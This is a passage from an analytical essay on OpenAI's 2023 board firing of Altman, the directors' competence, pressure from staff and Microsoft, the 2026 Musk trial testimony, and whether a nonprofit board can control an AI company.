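On Toner's account, Altman helped to keep the board small and then benefited from the complaint that it was not up to the job. But her side contributed to the deadlock too. The candidates she and McCauley wanted would have helped the board understand OpenAI's technology, but they were researchers, and Sutskever said the board lacked experience in board matters. Someone from Altman's list might have warned it to call Microsoft first. The directors who joined in March 2024 had that kind of background. They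 included a former general counsel of Sony, and OpenAI advertised their experience of leading global organisations.

But proposing safety candidates was not a fringe idea. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board one of the four, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Taylor praised his technical judgement, and the foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", much the same quality McCauley and Toner had been looking for in 2023.

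McCauley's defenders also argue that any board looks incompetent if its chief executive misleads it. Directors who meet a few times a year know mostly what management tells them. Toner told the jury that the board was routinely uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

This is a good defence of the directors' ignorance, but a weaker defence of their response to it. They were badly served when they first heard of the company's most important product, ChatGPT, on social media. But they also had a warning, a year before the firing, and could have responded by demanding regular reports or setting up their own lines to staff. Within four months, the new board created a whistleblower hotline and extra committees and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. The old board could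 have done the same. Brockman chaired it and Altman sat on it, so the independent directors were not solely to blame for the omission, but supervising Altman was their job more than anyone else's.

### D'Angelo and the decision itself

Critics who attribute the decision to fire Altman to McCauley's and Toner's inexperience have to explain why Adam D'Angelo also voted for it. He was the chief executive of a technology company at the time, and had been an independent director for longer than anyone else on the board. He saw much the same evidence as they did, and had probably asked for Sutskever's memo himself.

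D'Angelo's vote does not prove that the decision was right. Altman had tried to remove him from the board that April, so he had a grievance, and running a company is different from supervising the person who runs one. D'Angelo also took part in the same hurried process, which suggests that business experience did not protect him from its mistakes.

D'Angelo may have kept his seat because both sides could deal with him, so his staying doesn't show that they approved of his judgement. During the negotiations, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the others to agree to a new "configuration" of the board. The following March, Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. If Taylor meant the whole board, D'Angelo had endorsed Altman less than four months after voting to dismiss him. Perhaps the review changed his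 mind, or he thought a second attempt to remove Altman would destroy the company.

The case for the directors' decision depends on how serious it is for a chief executive to mislead a nonprofit's board. David Schizer, the governance expert Musk's side hired, told the jury that a board may discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He said the board could not accept a false claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review, even if the model later turned out to be safe. Schizer had earned at least $300,000 from the case, and he assumed the facts Musk's lawyer gave him were true. The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the court did not have to decide whether Altman deserved to be fired.

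Marcus defends the directors' good faith. He points out that they gave up their seats and let Altman return when the alternative was the company's collapse, which he takes as proof that they wanted to preserve OpenAI all along. This is persuasive about their motives, but it doesn't answer Nadella's complaint about how they acted.

### McCauley's share

Very little of the evidence on competence is specifically about McCauley. Sutskever wrote the memo, probably at D'Angelo's request, and relied on Murati. Nothing in the published testimony suggests that McCauley led the inquiry, chose Murati as interim chief executive on her own or insisted on silence. The only evidence specifically about her is Sutskever's hesitant testimony on how often she came to the office and how well she knew the company, and he said much the same about Toner.

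McCauley shares responsibility for the board's collective failures, and for some of them more than Toner. She signed the document that dismissed Altman, and she could have insisted on hearing his side first. She had been a director for almost three years when Toner arrived, so she had more time to notice that the board relied on Altman for its information. But D'Angelo had served even longer, and critics of the directors' inexperience seldom mention him.

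## What the episode shows about nonprofit control of an AI company

More experienced directors might have handled the firing better, but experience alone probably would not have made it last. On 17 November 2023 the board had every formal power it needed, yet its decision held for only five days.

The board had the legal power to hire, fire and make decisions for OpenAI, but it could not make those decisions hold when staff, investors and partners resisted. The directors kept their legal powers throughout that week, but they gave in because they could no longer use them without wrecking the company.

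### How the directors lost practical control

Altman's firing put in doubt a sale of OpenAI employees' shares that was in its final stages, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The buyers, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were to pay a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They planned to spend up to $1 billion, perhaps more, and the deal was back on track as soon as Altman returned, as Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though other shareholders could sell too and some employees surely held far more than others. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to reinstate Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in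 face of staff revolt* (2023).

We can't know how many people supported Altman for the money. In their letter, employees said the directors had "undermined our mission and company", and many may have meant it, since the board had given them no reasons for its actions. But OpenAI's structure was supposed to work when money and the mission conflicted. Its rules kept directors with a financial stake out of votes where the two might conflict, but no rule could similarly exclude employees, who can resist a decision by leaving.

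Microsoft made it easy to leave OpenAI by promising jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News.

Microsoft's offer was credible because of what it had already bought. In three deals between 2019 and 2023, it had obtained an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell them too. It had also won the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" affecting that business, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella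 why he had said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, which Microsoft would still have if OpenAI imploded. Because it would keep the technology, Microsoft did not need a seat on the board.

More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed the staff letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it. By the end of Monday 20 November, the count was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times. The signatories said they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Taylor became chair that week.

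Sutskever also signed, and so called for his own resignation. People familiar with the matter told The Irish Times that staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides. At the trial he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". In his deposition he said he had not been worried about losing his equity.

Even then, the other three directors had a majority on the board, which now had four members. They were reportedly willing to see whether the staff would really quit. But the longer they held out, the less of the company there would be left to control. Customers were approaching the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce was publicly offering to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

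The directors still had enough practical control to win some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the letter had demanded that the whole board resign, and Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

The board's practical control had been weak long before the revolt, because the directors relied on Altman to tell them what was happening. The nonprofit structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice's report of McCauley's testimony. She told the jury of growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner, whom Marcus quotes, said Altman's inaccurate information had made it "basically impossible to know how well those safety processes were working".

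This may help explain why the directors dismissed Altman without first trying something milder. A milder remedy, such as ordering him to send every new model to the safety board, would have required them to check that he complied, and they had few ways to check without relying on him.

### Could the directors have let OpenAI collapse?

Sutskever recalled Toner telling OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and thought she had put it even more directly. Marcus quotes a milder version, in which she said it "could be" consistent.

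The milder version is hard to fault, given the duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission that Schizer described to the jury. For OpenAI's directors, the company was a means of pursuing that mission. If it had become a danger to humanity, they would have breached their duty by keeping it running for the sake of its investors and employees.

Care includes considering the consequences of a decision. If OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, most of its researchers would probably have moved to Microsoft, which had the licence and the computers. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. The researchers would have gone on building much the same systems without a charity overseeing them, so the nonprofit would have lost its influence over the technology without slowing its development much.

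That is a good reason to agree with Sutskever that a collapse at that moment would not have served the mission. He and Toner may not have disagreed about the principle, since he allowed for extreme circumstances. If a model had been about to cause serious harm and only OpenAI could run it, closing the company might have been right. The directors never claimed they faced such a situation. Marcus distinguishes what they were prepared to do in the worst case from what they preferred, which was to keep OpenAI going.

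A bargaining argument also supports Toner's position. If everyone knows that a board will never accept the company's collapse, employees can overturn any decision by threatening to leave together. A board therefore has to be willing to lose the company in some circumstances, or its legal control is worth very little. OpenAI's directors gained no leverage from being willing to do so, because the employees who might have feared a collapse had other jobs waiting.

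### The exchange in The Economist

McCauley and Toner stood by Altman's dismissal in an invited article for The Economist in May 2024. They cited the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", according to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. They thought that events since then, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, boded ill for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance*, they argued that without outside regulation AI companies cannot reliably put the public good ahead of shareholders' interests.

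The events of November 2023 support McCauley and Toner. Employees with shares, investors, and Microsoft, with its licence, all had financial reasons to oppose the board, and directors with no financial stake lost within five days. But this is a single case, and the directors had made themselves easy to beat by refusing to explain their actions. The evidence would be much stronger if the board had given its reasons and still lost.

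Some later testimony supports this. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, and Campbell learned at the end of that year that it would disband her team too. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed huge amounts of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever disagreed in his testimony: "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." If he is right, a nonprofit that wants to build advanced AI has to take investors' money and face pressure from them.

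Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replied to McCauley and Toner in The Economist four days later. They agreed that AI needed effective regulation, but denied that OpenAI's governance had failed. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing, and a new safety committee that directors would lead. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) quotes their statement that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

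Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers had rebutted a claim nobody had made. The old board had complained about candour, a word Taylor and Summers never used. He also rejected their point about ChatGPT, which an anonymous poster on X had made too, arguing that ChatGPT was a product for the public while the earlier version was a tool for programmers.

The bigger problem is that their impression of Altman as forthcoming does not establish that he was, because a chief executive who is good at withholding information will seem forthcoming to the directors he withholds it from. The new board's whistleblower hotline is more reassuring because it gives directors a source of information that does not depend on him.

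The staff letter had proposed Taylor as a director, Altman had suggested him before the firing, and jurors saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed board candidates after Altman's return. Even if the new directors, Taylor and Summers, were excellent, the chief executive and the largest investor should not have much say in who supervises the company.

### Schizer's testimony and the 2025 restructuring

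Schizer was more hopeful than McCauley and Toner. He thought a nonprofit could control a company if its board followed customary nonprofit practices, and that OpenAI's board had not. Assuming the facts Musk's lawyer gave him were true, he said Altman's failure to give directors complete and reliable information was unacceptable. He also testified about directors' independence. In practice, his approach would probably mean giving the board a right to get information directly from staff and choosing directors who have no obligations to the chief executive.

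Both reforms would have helped in 2023, when the directors relied on secondhand evidence and then struggled to persuade anyone. But three of the four who voted to remove Altman were already independent, and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff would have stood even if the board had had better evidence. Better information helps a board make the right decision and perhaps win over some of the staff, but the staff can still leave.

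Schizer also testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023, and again in the restructuring of 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, responded that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer said he did not need to understand AI to know what a board's responsibilities were. Jackson then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

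Jackson had a fair point about wealth, but a rich nonprofit may still have little control over its company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept legal control of OpenAI Group after the restructuring. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the organisation. Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, which its first agreements had excluded, and its returns are no longer capped. Nadella acknowledged at trial that Microsoft now holds a larger stake in the company than the nonprofit, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

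The foundation can still overrule the company, but those opposing it would have more money at stake than ever. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

The foundation is also not very separate from the company it controls. In May 2026 it had eight directors, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped make.

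Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 partly fixed this. He joined the foundation's board and its safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano was one of the safety researchers whom the board had considered in 2023. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at roughly 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and says the numbers are subjective.

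Christiano's appointment supports Taylor and Summers's view that a better board can do better. But he wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and doesn't ask anyone to trust the board. He also believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

### Is a mission board a bad design?

Some people doubt that OpenAI's arrangement could work under any directors. During the crisis, Ibrahim Ajami, head of ventures at the Abu Dhabi investor Mubadala Capital, said the chaos showed why "it's very difficult to underwrite these companies today". He said that long-term investors look at a company's customers, partnerships and talent, and that the state of all three at OpenAI was now unclear. Mubadala had not invested in OpenAI but had a partnership with Microsoft.

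Ajami was describing a risk to investors, but his remark also suggests a theory of governance. A company that builds advanced AI depends on employees and investors who expect a return. If they will not accept the decisions of a board with a different goal, the board can destroy the company but not direct it. Marcus came to a similar conclusion from the opposite side, writing in 2024 that if OpenAI could not assemble a board that honoured its legal commitments, it should dissolve the nonprofit, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had urged.

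OpenAI replied at the trial that the design is ordinary. Its expert, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said some charities owned companies much larger than themselves, and gave the example of the trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site.

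The more chocolate Hershey sells, the more money there is for the school its trust supports, so the trust seldom has a reason to hold the company back. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, is there partly to stop the company from doing profitable things that are dangerous. Hemel's figures show that charities often own businesses, but they provide little evidence about whether a charity can restrain one.

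Investors evidently no longer share Ajami's worry, given OpenAI's current valuation with a foundation still in charge. Perhaps they have concluded that a mission-driven board is compatible with good returns. They may also have learned from the events of November 2023 that such a board will find it very hard to act against them.

### Enforcement from outside

ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose?* raises the problem of who has the standing, the incentive and the power to correct a board that drifts from its mission. Shareholders can do this at an ordinary company, but a nonprofit has no shareholders.

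Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years according to KTVU, sued the company for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling in OpenAI’s favor* (2026). The judge adopted their verdict.

The verdict is little evidence of whether the present structure works. The restructuring took place after Musk had sued, so the judge limited what lawyers could ask about it. She also disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the role of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring for a year and obtained governance commitments from OpenAI. So far the two officials have had more success than Musk in holding the nonprofit to its purpose, which supports McCauley and Toner's view that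 oversight has to come from public authorities.

The main objection to relying on governments is that most are reluctant to regulate AI. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, states outside the European Union and, at times, China have worried more about regulating AI too much than too little. In their reply to McCauley and Toner, Taylor and Summers pointed to voluntary safety commitments OpenAI had made to the White House, Business Insider reported. A government cannot easily enforce voluntary commitments, but a binding rule could require outside audits. An auditor who reported directly to the foundation's directors could tell them whether a model had gone through its safety review, so they would not have to rely on the chief executive's account.
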